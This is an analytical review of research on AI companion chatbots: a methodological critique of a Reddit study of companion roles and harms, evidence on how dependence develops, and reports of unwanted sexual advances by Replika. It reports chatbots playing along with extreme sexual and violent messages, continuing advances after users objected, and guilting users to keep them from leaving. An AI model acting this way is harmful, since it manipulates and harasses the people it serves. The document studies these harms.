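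The researchers illustrate their method with a post by a user who sent an AI companion a picture of a burrito and ended up "blushing and squirming and completely distracted at work". They first used Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to decide whether each post contained an interaction, which they define as a two-way exchange in which a person expresses an emotional, cognitive or social need and the companion responds. The burrito post counted, although the user doesn't say what the chatbot replied.

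Llama found 8,207 interactions, or about one for every 30 posts, though a single post can contain several. The definition probably excludes some serious complaints, such as "I have lost a year to this app," because they don't describe an exchange.

### Metaphor identification

To work out which role the companion was playing, the team next adapted the Metaphor Identification Procedure, which linguists use to decide which words in a text are metaphors. In the original procedure, described in *MIP* (Pragglejaz Group, 2007), the analyst reads the whole text, divides it into words and fixed expressions, and compares the meaning of each one in context with its most basic current meaning, which is usually more concrete or bodily. If the two meanings contrast, but a reader can understand one by comparison with the other, the word is a metaphor.

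The group's worked example is a newspaper sentence about Sonia Gandhi, who had "struggled" to convince Indians that she was fit to lead. "Struggled" is a metaphor because its basic meaning is a physical fight, but "convince" is not, because it has no more basic meaning. Even experts disagree fairly often about which words are metaphors. Six linguists who had worked on the method together for five years reached an average kappa of .70 on a news article and .56 on a television discussion.

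In Agarwal and colleagues' version, Llama scored each expression from 0 (literal) to 3 (strongly metaphorical) and then completed the sentence "AI is like [role] because [reason]". For example, one user mentioned that "Leo as my bestie" had suggested a film on a bad night. The basic meaning of "bestie" is a close human friend, so Llama gave it a 2 and assigned the role of friend.

The burrito post contains no such word. "Him" suggests a male companion, but not necessarily a boyfriend. Llama still wrote that AI is like a boyfriend because it engages in "enjoyable and intimate activities". That is a sensible guess about the relationship, based on the blushing, but the original procedure only marks words. The role labels for posts like this one therefore have little of that procedure's rigor.

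Language models are also imperfect at the original task. In *Metaphor identification using large language models* (Fuoli, Huang and colleagues, 2025), ten models marked the metaphors in film reviews. The best reached a median F1 score of .79, where F1 combines the share of marked words that are correct with the share of real metaphors found. Open models scored about .20 lower than closed ones, but the largest Llama tested had 8 billion parameters, so the 70-billion version may well do better.

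### How ten roles emerged

Llama's completed sentences contained many role words, such as boyfriend, mentor and bestie. To group them, the researchers converted the reasons into embeddings and clustered these, starting with each reason in its own cluster and repeatedly merging the closest clusters. They settled on 18 clusters because that number gave the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer items are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. They then merged the 18 clusters by hand into ten roles.

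They clustered the reasons rather than the role words because the reasons describe what the chatbot did. A role in this study therefore belongs to a single interaction, and the same chatbot can change roles within one post. Elsewhere in the literature and in everyday speech, a role belongs to a relationship, such as having an AI boyfriend for months.

A boyfriend companion who gives unwelcome advice can be recorded as a coach, as the example in the researchers' instructions to Llama shows. In it, a user exchanges hugs and goodnight kisses with a companion called Riku. Later the user tells Riku some good news and is shocked when Riku says they should also share it with real people. The instructions label Riku a boyfriend in the first interaction and a mentor in the second, and the team's coach category includes mentors.

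The counts for each role below are the percentages applied to 8,207 interactions. The guardian figure is the total minus the figures for the other nine roles.

| Role | Share of interactions | Approximate number | Harms that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 36% | 2,950 | Emotional disruption, boundary violations, relational harm |
| Romantic partner | 31% | 2,540 | Emotional disruption, boundary violations, relational harm |
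| Coach | 13% | 1,070 | Safety concerns, interaction breakdowns, inappropriate control or aggression |
| Guardian | 5–6% | 420–470 | Safety concerns, interaction breakdowns, inappropriate control or aggression |
| Therapist | 5.1% | 420 | None singled out |
| Artist | 5.0% | 410 | Echo chambers, behavioral manipulation, misunderstandings |
| Twin | 1.9% | 160 | Identity confusion, emotional discomfort |
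| Soulmate | 1.8% | 140 | Emotional disruption, boundary violations, relational harm |
| Philosopher | 0.82% | 67 | Echo chambers, behavioral manipulation, misunderstandings |
| Caretaker | 0.65% | 53 | Safety concerns, interaction breakdowns, inappropriate control or aggression |

A companion in the guardian role warns the user against something harmful. One told a user that rubbing would make an inflammation worse. A caretaker helps with a personal struggle, such as eating and taking medication during an eating disorder. A twin seems to share the user's nature, and an artist makes pictures.

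Each role's share of the interactions depends on which forums the team chose and what people there find worth posting, so it does not show how common the role is among companion users. Romantic partners and soulmates together make up about a third of the interactions. NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions* reports that about 63% of nearly 1,500 popular Character.AI chatbots were built for romance or intimacy. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first counts interactions and the second counts chatbots.

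### Ten kinds of conversation

Llama also labeled each interaction with any of ten social dimensions that applied: knowledge, power, status, trust, support, romance, similarity, identity, fun and conflict. The dimensions come from *Coloring in the Links* (2019), in which Deri and colleagues reviewed decades of research on how people categorize their relationships. Status means giving admiration or thanks, and identity means a shared sense of belonging to a group. Power is the ability to influence or control what someone else does, whether or not that person is willing.

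*Ten Social Dimensions of Conversations and Relationships* (Choi, Aiello and colleagues, 2020) showed that software can detect the dimensions in text. Crowdworkers labeled about 8,700 sentences from Reddit, film scripts and emails from the energy company Enron, and the researchers trained classifiers on the labels. Given one sentence that expressed a dimension and one that did not, the best type of classifier scored the first one higher about 85% of the time on average.

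In the companion data, 73% of interactions involved support. Romance was most common with companions cast as soulmates (34%) and romantic partners (30%), while knowledge was most common with philosophers (49%), coaches (40%) and therapists (30%). Identity was most common with twins (19%), fun with artists (16%) and power with guardians (10%).

Two of these numbers are lower than one would expect. Only 30% of interactions with romantic partners were labelled romantic, so either AI partners spend most of their time comforting and chatting, as human partners do, or one of the two labels misses many cases. The figure for guardians matters more for the argument about authority. Power is the closest thing to authority that the team measured, and it appeared in only 10% of interactions with guardians, the role where it was most common. Llama's example of power was also odd, because the user had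 asked to be influenced and wanted a stern push to stop procrastinating.

People often disagree about these dimensions. In *P1SCO*, Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello (2026) had 543 people label comments from Instagram, YouTube and Reddit. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was highest for conflict (.32 to .44) and much lower for romance (.12 to .18), power (.04 to .08) and trust (.02 to .06). The researchers prefer average pairwise kappa, which gives much higher values, and regard the disagreement as real variation in how people read a comment. For example, men sometimes saw romance where women saw knowledge, trust or support, although the differences between the sexes were modest.

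If readers differ this much, an interaction's label depends partly on who assigns it. Agarwal and colleagues report a kappa of .78 for the same ten dimensions, but based on only 40 interactions. Their annotators may also have agreed more easily because they all had master's degrees and because posts about companions may be easier to label than random comments.

### From a post to a harm

To extract harms, Llama completed another sentence, "the post's author was harmed by the AI because the AI ...". It was supposed to use one of the user's own verbs and to return "none" if there was no harm. For the burrito post, it wrote that the AI "distracted them at work". It also completed a matching sentence about benefits, writing that the AI provided emotional engagement and enjoyment that lifted the user's mood.

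The user does not complain, and the post reads at least as much like delight as regret. Llama inferred the harm from the word "distracted". The sentence is also worded so that if someone mentions losing sleep or feeling anxious, it can only be recorded as something the AI did. A table built from these sentences therefore cannot show how often users themselves blame the companion.

Agarwal and colleagues describe their method as recording explicit harms, but they instruct Llama to identify "implicit or explicit" risks and benefits. In their example of a harm, a user became anxious because their romantic roleplay stopped working and ChatGPT now refused all talk of romance. The model answer is "the AI caused anxiety". This is a perceived harm, but the user is suffering from too little closeness, or from losing it suddenly. The complaint would probably go into the data as distress from a romantic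 partner, and a reader who attributed that distress to over-intimacy would have this user's problem backwards.

Llama produced 10,852 harm sentences from 8,207 interactions, an average of more than one each, even though many interactions presumably involved no harm. This may be because the instructions in the paper's appendix give Llama a whole post rather than a single interaction. If so, a harm from one part of a post could be attached to a role from another part. For example, the shock Riku's user felt at being told to meet people might be attributed to the boyfriend role, the mentor role or both.

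There were 11,245 benefit sentences, so benefits and harms were almost equally common. In the Elon University survey, far more companion users said they feel better after talking to AI than said they feel worse. The simpler of two possible explanations for this difference is that Llama had one blank to fill for benefits and one for harms, and usually filled both. The other is that Reddit users are unhappier than survey respondents.

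The researchers clustered the harm sentences the same way they clustered the roles and found eight themes. Emotional distress was the most widespread. Their descriptions of manipulation differ. They associate it with soulmates in the abstract, find it across all roles in the results, and describe it in a caption as concentrated in roles such as twin, philosopher and guardian. These statements could all be partly true, but they don't make clear which companions manipulate people.

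### Over-intimacy, authority and epistemic influence as an interpretation

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harms they list to the over-intimacy, authority or epistemic influence "inherent to each metaphorical role". Friends, partners and soulmates are close to the user, so their harms come from over-intimacy. Coaches, guardians and caretakers direct the user, so their harms come from authority. Philosophers discuss ideas, so the natural risk is an echo chamber.

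A direct test would have recorded whether users found the closeness unwelcome, acted against their own judgment or changed their beliefs, but Llama's labels covered none of these. The labels for power, trust and knowledge come closest, but a conversation can be labeled as an exchange of knowledge without distorting anyone's beliefs, such as when someone learns a fact about sleep.

The link between roles and harms also results partly from how they were labeled. Llama called a companion a guardian when it restrained or protected the user, and the team grouped those descriptions into the guardian category, so complaints about control are to be expected there. Similarly, a companion is called a twin because it resembles the user, and confusion about identity is nearly the same observation described as a harm. Since one model produced both labels from the same few sentences, some association would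 appear even if roles had no effect on users.

The artist role fits the scheme least well. In the study's example, ChatGPT draws a latte pattern, apologizes because the first attempt failed, and offers to try again. Users will obviously complain of misunderstandings when a chatbot draws the wrong picture, but such misunderstandings have little to do with what users believe about the world.

### Signs of addiction by role

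Finally, the team used Llama to check each interaction for Griffiths' six components of addiction. They renamed some of them, calling salience "temperament modified by chatbot", conflict "life disruption" and tolerance "attachment". Mood modification was the most common sign in every role and reached 38% with romantic partners. Salience was most common with soulmates (32%) and romantic partners (29%). Life disruption was most common with coaches (25%), followed by guardians (19%) and friends (17%).

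The new names do not always match the old ones. The instructions given to Llama correctly define tolerance as a need for more and more use, but the example they give is a user who became attached to a chatbot and talked to it every day. Shen and colleagues rarely found tolerance, while Agarwal and colleagues report it in 15% of interactions with romantic-partner chatbots. Most of that 15% is probably ordinary attachment.

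The burrito post was labeled with two signs, mood modification and salience. Mood modification is reasonable, but one flustered afternoon is poor evidence of salience, which means that a chatbot dominates someone's life. If the post shows any warning sign, it is conflict, which the instructions define to include harm to someone's performance at work, but the post was not labeled with conflict. The researchers chose this post to explain their method, so it is unlikely to be one of the worst cases.

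### How well the labels held up

Six annotators with master's degrees in computer science or psychology checked every step, and three of them rated each item. The harm sentences and addiction signs share one kappa because the researchers checked them together.

| Llama's output | What the annotators did | Kappa between annotators | Llama's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | Judged Llama's answer | .89 | .96 |
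| Roles | Judged Llama's answer | .83 | .94 |
| Benefit sentences | Judged Llama's answer | .82 | .93 |
| Harm sentences | Judged Llama's answer | .77 | .93 |
| Addiction signs | Chose the labels themselves | .77 | .80 |
| Conversation types | Chose the labels themselves | .78 | .78 |

Llama scored .93 or more where people saw its answer and said whether it was right, and .80 or less where they gave their own. Some of the gap must reflect difficulty, since picking several labels from a list is harder than answering yes or no. But seeing an answer first also sways people. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers label quotations from community discussions in New York. The crowdworkers' majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when they worked unaided and by 81% to 87% when they saw its suggestions. The same GPT-4 labels had a measured F1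 score of .47 against the unaided answers and .79 against the answers of people who had seen them.

Llama's true accuracy on roles and harms is therefore probably below .93. Most people would say yes if asked whether "boyfriend" fits the burrito example, but some might have said "friend with benefits" or "flirt" if asked to name the role themselves. The study's design can't show how many. Annotators also judged only what Llama extracted, so they couldn't notice what it missed.

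The checks were also small. An accuracy of .93 on 40 items means about three mistakes, and the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 97%. A random sample of 40 interactions would include about two from the four rarest roles combined (twins, soulmates, philosophers and caretakers), so the labels for those roles are in effect unvalidated.

### Small roles and hidden sizes

Results for the rare roles would be imprecise even if every label were correct. There are about 67 philosopher interactions, so the finding that 49% of them involve knowledge has a margin of error of 12 percentage points. The team does not give percentages for the harms. It calculated how often each theme came up in each role, and called the upper half of these frequencies "frequently reported" and the lower half "occasionally reported".

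Ten roles and eight themes make 80 combinations, of which about 40 will count as frequent however much harm there is. The split also hides how large the differences are. If the dividing line were 8%, a theme found in 9% of a role's interactions and one found in 60% would both be frequent, while one found in 7% would be occasional. Five of the 67 philosopher interactions is 7.5% and six is 9%, so a single post could change whether echo chambers count as a frequent harm of AI philosophers.

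The team used a chi-square test to check whether role and label are related. The test compares the counts in a table with those expected if rows and columns were unrelated. The results were highly significant (p = .00001 for conversation types and p = .00019 for addiction signs). However, the test is valid only if each observation falls into one cell and is independent of the others. An interaction labeled support, fun and romance falls into three cells, and Riku's two interactions come from the same user. The p-values are therefore unreliable, and even correct ones would show only that some roles differ from others, not that coaches do.

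Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. Reddit users may be more engaged or reflective than others, or may post because something extreme happened to them, and their posts may not describe their experience accurately. The study doesn't track interactions over time, so it cannot follow a friendship that turns into a romance or a habit that turns harmful, and the researchers leave questions of cause to future longitudinal work. All the forums are in English. Another limit is that the researchers assigned each interaction only its most salient role, although they accept that some interactions fit several.

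The study's broad findings are the best supported. Friends, romantic partners and coaches each have more than a thousand interactions, and distress appears in nearly every role, so the difference in wording between complaints about closeness and complaints about advice probably doesn't come from just a few posts. The study also shows that people describe control and safety problems in forums devoted mainly to affection. A researcher looking only for dependence would have missed these problems. The harms reported from philosopher, caretaker and twin roles are better treated as anecdotes, and the three-part explanation as a hypothesis.

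### Why coaches?

The 25% figure for life disruption with coaches is the study's most surprising result and one of its better-supported ones. If the interactions were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 points for coaches and 1 point for friends, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 8-point gap between them. Mislabeling could still produce the gap if Llama wrongly detects life disruption more often in conversations about advice. Guardians are only 2 points above friends, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so those two roles may not differ.

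The researchers favor the explanation that coaches have authority, and that authority over someone's decisions can damage their work and relationships. The data also fit at least two other explanations.

The first is that people seek advice when their lives are already going badly. Someone who tells a companion that they are behind at work and fighting with their partner may get a plan for the week in reply. Llama would probably label the chatbot's role as coach because it gave guidance, and the harm as life disruption because the user described trouble at work and at home. That label implies that the chatbot caused the trouble, even though the trouble came first. Shen and colleagues' study lends some support to this explanation. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) lists chatbots' ability to fill roles that users felt their lives lacked among the factors behind chatbot addiction.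 A person who needs a coach that badly may have been struggling for some time.

The second explanation is that many of these coaches are partners and friends. The search phrases would find people with AI boyfriends and girlfriends rather than people who use ChatGPT to train for a marathon. The study's example of a coach is a companion whose user is pleased to realize that "he's not just here to validate me". When a companion like this tells a user to log off and see people, the user has often just described spending too much time with it. The instructions make the confusion more likely, because their example of life disruption is someone who wants to quit and can't. If this explanation is right, the disruption comes from closeness to a partner or friend that was counted as a coach because it gave good advice.

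The choice between these explanations matters for policy, because the researchers propose stricter rules for high-risk roles and give romantic companions, not coaches, as their example. Two people could settle much of the question in a week by reading a quarter of the coach interactions, about 270, and noting for each whether the trouble began before or after the advice and whether the user had followed it. The researchers intend to release the anonymized posts with their labels.

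## How closeness turns into dependence

Most accounts of how people become dependent on a companion chatbot describe the same sequence. The chatbot is available at any hour, so the user confides in it. It matches the user's emotional tone, remembers what they said and seems to care. The user comes to rely on it to manage their moods, and may then feel guilty about leaving it, neglect other people, or try to stop using it and fail. Researchers have pieced this sequence together from separate studies, none of which followed people through all of it. The evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others, and many users probably never reach the last ones.

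### Constant availability

A companion app answers within seconds at any hour, and the character never has plans of its own. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, collected accounts of what this means to young users. They started with 895,600 posts from 260 subreddits and kept those with keywords suggesting attachment, distress or overuse. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then picked out posts that someone aged 13 to 17 had probably written. In a test on 1,000 posts, 95% of those it picked were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the relevant ones. The model also copied out 17,053 passages from 3,930 posts. Software clustered the passages, and two researchers reviewed the clusters together and arrived at 53 topics in seven groups:

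| Group of topics | Posts | Share of the 3,930 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt, stigma, trouble at school, excessive screen time, loss of control | 1,730 | 44% |
| The companion as an always available source of support | 1,553 | 40% |
| Effects of dependence on relationships, well-being and sense of reality | 844 | 21% |
| Unwanted romantic, sexual or gendered behavior by the chatbot | 801 | 20% |
| Effects of roleplay on identity, memory and emotions | 664 | 17% |
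| Updates, subscriptions, filters and technical failures | 584 | 15% |
| Teenagers' particular vulnerability, and age restrictions | 401 | 10% |

A post can belong to several groups. The shares don't measure how common these experiences are among teenagers, because the keyword filter gave extra points to posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, and the researchers told the model to look for passages about dependence.

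The accounts are more useful for explaining the appeal. One user could get support when they needed it, without waiting for permission or an appointment. Another got most of what they wanted from the chatbot and found that real people now struggled to meet their expectations. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, reports similar experiences from a study of Replika based on Reddit posts and 21 interviews. Users valued having a friend who was always there, and some found it addictive.

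Companion chatbots are always available, while a human friend has to sleep and sometimes wants to talk about something else. This availability removes a limit on how much a user can talk, but it cannot explain who becomes dependent, since people who open the app once a week have the same access.

### Self-disclosure

People tell chatbots things they would hide from other people, because nobody is there to judge them. One user in the teenage accounts tried out different pronouns in a chat and realized that their assigned gender did not fit. According to social penetration theory, a long-standing account of how human relationships deepen, sharing personal information brings people closer, which leads them to share more.

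Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, measured this over time. They surveyed 303 American adults who used Replika or Character.AI, then invited those with longer chat histories to talk to a test chatbot once a week for four weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 and was given little more than instructions to act as a companion, listen and keep its answers short. Of those invited, 110 people took part in the first week and 84 in the fourth. After each session, participants rated the chatbot on the same 22 measures they had used for their own companion.

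The researchers conclude that people can develop the kind of relationship they have with their own companion in as few as four conversations with a generic chatbot, because ratings of the two converged on 16 of the 22 measures. The weekly figures suggest a less dramatic reading. This table shows how far the test bot's ratings fell below those of people's own companions, on scales that mostly ran from 1 to 7:

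| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Feeling of friendship | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Depth of disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Expected withdrawal | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On most measures the gap widened in the second week, then shrank to about what it had been after the first session. People seem to have brought their feelings about their own companion to the new bot, lost some enthusiasm, and regained it. Of the measures in the table, only depth of disclosure seems to fit a relationship that deepens with time. The paper's own figures show the gap on that measure narrowing by almost half as participants told the bot more intimate things, although the paper lists the measure as diverging.

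So disclosure can deepen within a month, though the study can't show that dependence follows from it. The study had no comparison group, and people who disliked the bot may have been more likely to drop out. In the survey of 303 users, people who felt more friendship towards their companion also engaged with it more and felt more dependent on it, but they answered all these questions at the same time, so the survey can't show which came first either. When the researchers placed engagement and disclosure before friendship in their statistical model, instead of after it, about half of the paths still held.

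### Emotional mirroring

Companies train chatbots on human ratings, which tend to reward replies that sound agreeable and empathetic. This leads the models to mirror the user's emotional tone. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) measured this in more than 30,000 conversations that people posted as screenshots in companion forums in 2022 and 2023. A model that reads images turned the screenshots into text with about 90% accuracy, and a classifier scored each message from 0 to 1 for eight emotions.

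The emotions in the chatbots' replies partly followed those in users' messages. When a user's message scored 0.10 higher on joy, the reply scored about 0.03 higher. The increase was about the same for love, about half as large for sadness, and roughly 0.01 for anger. Overall, the replies expressed less anger and disgust than the users' messages, and more joy and optimism.

Some of the statistics are weaker evidence than they look. Chu and colleagues report an average similarity of .46 between the emotions in a message and those in the reply, significantly above zero. But emotion scores are never negative, so this kind of similarity can't be either, and any overlap makes the average positive. A better test compared how emotions changed over the course of real conversations and randomly paired ones, and the real pairs matched more closely. Most replies that stay on topic would probably pass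 that test too, and the study had no conversations between people for comparison.

The chatbots also played along with roughly 60% to 70% of users' extreme sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones. These percentages are rough because they rely on labels from GPT-4.1, which were right for only 61% of a sample that people checked.

Chu and colleagues argue that mirroring engages the same psychological mechanisms that create bonds between people. They found evidence that chatbots mirror users, but did not measure whether anyone became attached. The typical screenshot in their data had five turns, and users often post the exchanges they find funny or shocking. An experiment could test whether mirroring creates attachment by randomly assigning people to chatbots that mirror more or less and measuring how close they feel to the chatbot after a few weeks.

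### Memory and apparent reciprocity

Namvarpour and colleagues think the relationship seems mutual because the chatbot's replies fit what the user has just said, the two share a past, and the chatbot seems to be someone. Without the shared past, a companion that matched the user's mood would still seem like a new acquaintance every day. A television character has a personality but cannot reply to the viewer. ELIZA, a text program from the 1960s, replied to its users but did not normally build up a long shared history with them. Companion apps offer all three elements through language models, stored memories and stable personas.

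The evidence that memory matters to users comes mostly from cases where it fails. Users described repeatedly reminding a character of the same facts, or copying old conversations into a new account to keep the relationship going, which suggests that the shared past mattered to them. But in Hwang and colleagues' study, the test bot's ratings fell in the week of the second session, when it could first draw on earlier chats. The novelty may have been wearing off at the same time, and the study had no version of the bot without memory for comparison.

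A companion can also seem to have needs. A 2022 study by Laestadius and colleagues examined 582 posts about mental health from the Replika forum, written between 2017 and 2021. The chatbots were far simpler than today's, yet some users became emotionally dependent in ways that resembled dependence on another person. The researchers noticed that, unlike in other kinds of technology dependence, users felt Replika had needs and emotions that they had to attend to. In the 2026 teenage accounts, one user's character acted upset whenever they said they would be away for a while.

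### Using the companion to manage moods

A user may go from telling the companion about a bad day to needing it to feel all right. Its instant replies and steady affirmation make it easier to turn to than a person or a walk. One sign of this change is distress when the companion is unavailable. One user in the teenage accounts had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down.

Hours of use are a poor guide to whether someone has become dependent on a chatbot. According to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, people with similar amounts of use can enjoy it casually, get some extra reassurance from it, or give it a central role in handling their emotions. The paper treats familiarity and affection as reasons to come back, and uses "dependence" only to describe how strongly someone relies on the conversation to manage distress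 and whether they keep control over their use.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey in which loneliness, trust and a tendency to see the chatbot as a person were associated with problematic use of Replika. Another survey, described in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, measured fear of rejection in human relationships. According to a later PsyPost article, people who feared rejection more reported more problematic use, particularly if they tended to see AI as humanlike.

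These findings fit a different account, in which the user's problems come before the dependence. *The adaptive ecological trap*, a study of adolescents, describes the compensatory model of internet use, which holds that people overuse a technology to make up for something missing in their lives, not because the technology is addictive. Chu and colleagues found that companion forums shared more members with mental health forums than with forums about human relationships. If the compensatory model is right, taking the companion away would leave the user with the original problem and one less way of coping with it. Both accounts can be true of the same person, since someone might start using a companion out of loneliness and then neglect the friends they still have.

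### Guilt, neglect and failed attempts to stop

Users describe the last step as harm more often than the earlier ones. In the teenage accounts, one user talked to a companion almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another kept choosing the chatbot over studying although exams were close. A third, whose grades alone would not have shown a problem, did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it because they were thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke.

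An earlier, smaller study by Namvarpour and other colleagues, from 2025, has better evidence of users' ages. It covers 318 posts from the Character.AI forum by users who said they were between 13 and 17. Many had started with creative play or a wish for support, and some went on to describe conflict, withdrawal and relapse. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) summarizes the study's findings as emotional attachment, escalating use and mixed feelings about overreliance. By contrast, Shen and colleagues, who sorted chatbot addiction into three types, seldom found tolerance, where users need ever more time for the same effect. Teenagers may differ from other users in this, or the two teams may have distinguished growing use from tolerance differently.

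The evidence that companion chatbots crowd out other people is mostly correlational. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes a survey of 496 people in China about Replika. Those who interacted with it more emotionally also communicated less well with people, and dependence statistically accounted for part of the link. But the researchers surveyed everyone only once, so the link may exist because people who already find conversation difficult prefer a chatbot.

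Failed attempts to stop are better evidence of dependence than long hours, because they show that users have fallen short of a goal they set themselves. Some users in Shen and colleagues' study described such relapses. Guilt may be one reason stopping is hard. In one account, a teenager felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it felt like hurting the chatbot.

### Why knowing that it is artificial is not enough

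The user who felt guilty about a crush knew that the chatbot was not real, and few of the other users described here were confused about this either. Namvarpour and colleagues found guilt, a sense of obligation and grief among people who fully understood what they were talking to. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study of users who grieved after an update changed their companion's personality.

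One explanation is that social reactions depend on cues more than on beliefs, much as people cry at films they know are fictional. Experiments dating back to the 1980s and 1990s have found that people are polite to computers and apply gender stereotypes to them without thinking that computers have feelings. Hwang and colleagues call this mindless interaction. When a character says it will be sad when the user leaves, it gives the usual cue for guilt, and the user can feel guilty before having time to reason about it.

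Another, simpler explanation for users' grief is that losing a companion chatbot also means losing a nightly routine, a reliable source of comfort and a long record of private conversations. These were real whether or not the chatbot felt anything.

Knowing that a companion is an AI may still weaken these emotions without removing them. Chu and colleagues cite research in which people felt less understood once they learned that a sympathetic reply came from an AI. Forum posts can't show how large this effect is, since people who felt no guilt have little reason to write about it. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine is unlikely to help much if they already know.

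A few users had trouble separating their chats from ordinary life. One sometimes could not tell whether a remembered event had happened in a chat. This is a separate problem from guilt, and a reminder might be more useful for it.

### Addiction, attachment or neither

Researchers disagree about what to call dependence on a chatbot. In attachment theory, a bond counts as attachment if the person wants to stay close to the other party, turns to them for comfort in distress, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from them. Addiction means losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite serious harm. Someone can like a chatbot and use it every day without meeting either definition.

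A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, applied strict definitions like these to 12 studies of robots and chatbots. According to *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026), the review concluded that the studies did not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. The reviewers see a wide spectrum of involvement and no single path from warm feelings to a disorder, which suggests that users don't normally go through the sequence above.

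The records of the review's original literature search were lost, so the team verified each included study afterward and describes the resulting set as non-exhaustive. The twelve studies span care robots, scripted chatbots and language models, so few can be about today's companions. The review also stops at 2025, too early to include the larger of the two studies of teenagers. It concludes that research has not yet established addiction, which leaves open whether later studies will.

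Those who favor the word "addiction" point to users who report relapse and damage to their schoolwork or relationships. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose a behavioral addiction framework for intensive chatbot use, partly because clinicians have observed that such use can destabilize vulnerable people. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a scoping review, notes that some researchers have adapted criteria from the American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5, although no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction exists. The reports of relapse are hard to dismiss, but a forum post rarely shows how severe the impairment was or how long it lasted, which a clinician would need to know.

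Papers disagree most clearly about how to explain users' distress when they lose a companion. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* discusses the grief, anger and distress that followed when Replika removed erotic roleplay, and compares them to withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* allows that addiction may be involved, but adds that distress may be an expected response to suddenly losing a source of support, and partly a consumer protection issue.

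These two readings lead to different predictions. If users are withdrawing from an activity, a similar chatbot should relieve them, as another casino would a gambler, but it should help much less if they are grieving for a particular companion. Some reports fit each reading. One user in the teenage accounts could have recreated a character on another service but said it would not feel like the same companion. But the roleplayers Shen and colleagues studied often did well when they replaced the chatbot with writing or other hobbies.

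Hwang and colleagues' figures for expected withdrawal are inconclusive. Participants expected to miss the test bot less than their own companion, and the gap was as wide after four weeks as after one. Four short sessions may be too few to form a habit or a bond. The questions were also hypothetical, asking whether people could see themselves becoming restless if they had to stop.

The case for attachment has a similar weakness. Users have described all four functions, but the descriptions come from different people. One user described something like a secure base when he practiced romantic conversations with an AI and then found the confidence to tell his crush how he felt. A Harvard summary of research by Julian De Freitas calls companions "hyper attachment objects" and reports that Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, but closeness is only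 part of attachment. A Neuroscience News article on a new questionnaire about attachment to AI cautions that the results do not mean people are forming genuine emotional attachments to AI.

### Evidence that would decide the matter

A study could separate these explanations by recruiting people before they start using a companion and following them for a year or more. It would combine usage logs with regular measures of sleep, loneliness, time spent with friends and attempts to cut down. If loneliness and conflict were high at the start and did not get worse, compensation would be the better explanation. If people who were doing well lost control of their use and then began to neglect work and friends, the case for addiction would be much stronger, especially if clinicians who interviewed them found lasting impairment.

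Experiments with breaks would help too. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, Dolan (2026) describes a Stanford-led trial in which regular ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks, felt less lonely and saw more people in person. Most of them used AI mainly for everyday work tasks, so the result is only weak evidence about dependence on companions, but it shows that such a trial is feasible. A version for companion users could record cravings, mood and relapses each day. It could also give some participants a different chatbot halfway through and return others to their own, to test whether they missed chatting in general or their particular companion.

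Researchers would need a different test for attachment. They could put users under mild stress, let each one talk to their own companion, an unfamiliar chatbot or a friend, and measure how quickly they calm down. If users calmed down no faster with their own companion than with the unfamiliar chatbot, it would be hard to argue that the companion serves as a safe haven in the way an attachment figure does.

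Whether a user is addicted, grieving or lonely would affect treatment. Someone with an addiction may need help controlling or ending their use, while a grieving user may need time and a gradual goodbye. A lonely user may mainly need other people, and could be worse off if a therapist started by deleting the app.

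## Unwanted advances, emotional pressure and guilt at parting

Dependence usually grows out of closeness that the user welcomed, but other users complain of closeness they never wanted. Their chatbot flirts although they asked for a friend, keeps demanding reassurance, or pleads with them not to log off. These complaints are easier to check than complaints of dependence because the behavior appears in the chat. Most of the evidence about sexual advances concerns Replika between 2017 and 2023, while the studies of how chatbots respond when users try to leave date from 2025 and 2026.

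### Sexual advances from Replika

Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews and used software to pick out the 35,105 that were negative. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment. Human annotators read the flagged reviews and kept 800, about 2% of the negative ones. The true share may be higher, because nobody read the reviews that GPT-3.5 did not flag, apart from a test sample of 500, and because the length limit removed the most detailed accounts.

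The team coded what each review complained of, and a review could have more than one code:

| Complaint | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances that continued after the user objected | 177 | 22% |
| Unwanted photos, or requests for photos | 106 | 13% |
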